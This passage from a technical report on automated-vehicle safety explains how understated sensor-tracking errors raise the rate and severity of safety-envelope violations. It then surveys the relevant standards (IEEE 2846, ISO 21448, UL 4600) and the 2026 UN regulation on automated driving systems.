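Even that is too optimistic, because larger errors also make the collisions worse. With correctly stated normal errors and β = 0.001, a violation leaves the gap 0.75 m too short on average, compared with 2.3 m if the true spread is double the stated one. If the lead car has stopped and the ego vehicle is braking at 5 m/s², the impact speeds are about 2.7 m/s and 4.8 m/s. Understating the spread therefore increases the number of violations, the share of them that lead to a collision and the share of collisions that are fatal.

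The multiplication assumes that hard braking is unrelated to tracking errors, as does the collision estimate by Oboril and colleagues. The harm also depends on what the ego vehicle is about to do, which the risk test of Antonante and colleagues takes into account. A complete safety argument would have to combine the violation frequency with data on driving situations, braking and crashes, and include evidence that the numbers still hold when these events occur together.

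### What standards and rules require

Engineers can't take β directly from a standard. IEEE 2846, published in 2022, covers the assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake. It is therefore more relevant to $b_{\max}$ than to the probability of an estimation error.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or sensors are inadequate. Hoss and colleagues reviewed its forerunner, ISO/PAS 21448, which requires developers to identify conditions, such as bad weather, that could trigger dangerous behaviour. The forerunner lists points to consider when testing perception but does not specify the tests. The full 2022 standard has developers define their own acceptance criteria. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, is more specific about evidence. Manufacturers must report at least the rates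 of missed and phantom objects, but they have some freedom in how they show that those rates are good enough.

The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The draft's central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Manufacturers also need audited safety management systems, and their test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

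This differs from setting a limit such as β = 10⁻⁶. The drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria, according to a report on the March 2026 negotiations published by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. Even the comparison with a human driver is open to interpretation. In May 2026, the UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine the human driver's level, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly.

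A manufacturer could include a probabilistic envelope in such a safety case, but would have to justify the choice of β and show that the real violation frequency matches it. Monitoring cars in service could help check that frequency, because they meet conditions that test drives miss and a fleet can record how often later measurements contradict the tracker's stated errors. Those records would still omit cars that the tracker never detected, unless another sensor or a crash revealed them.
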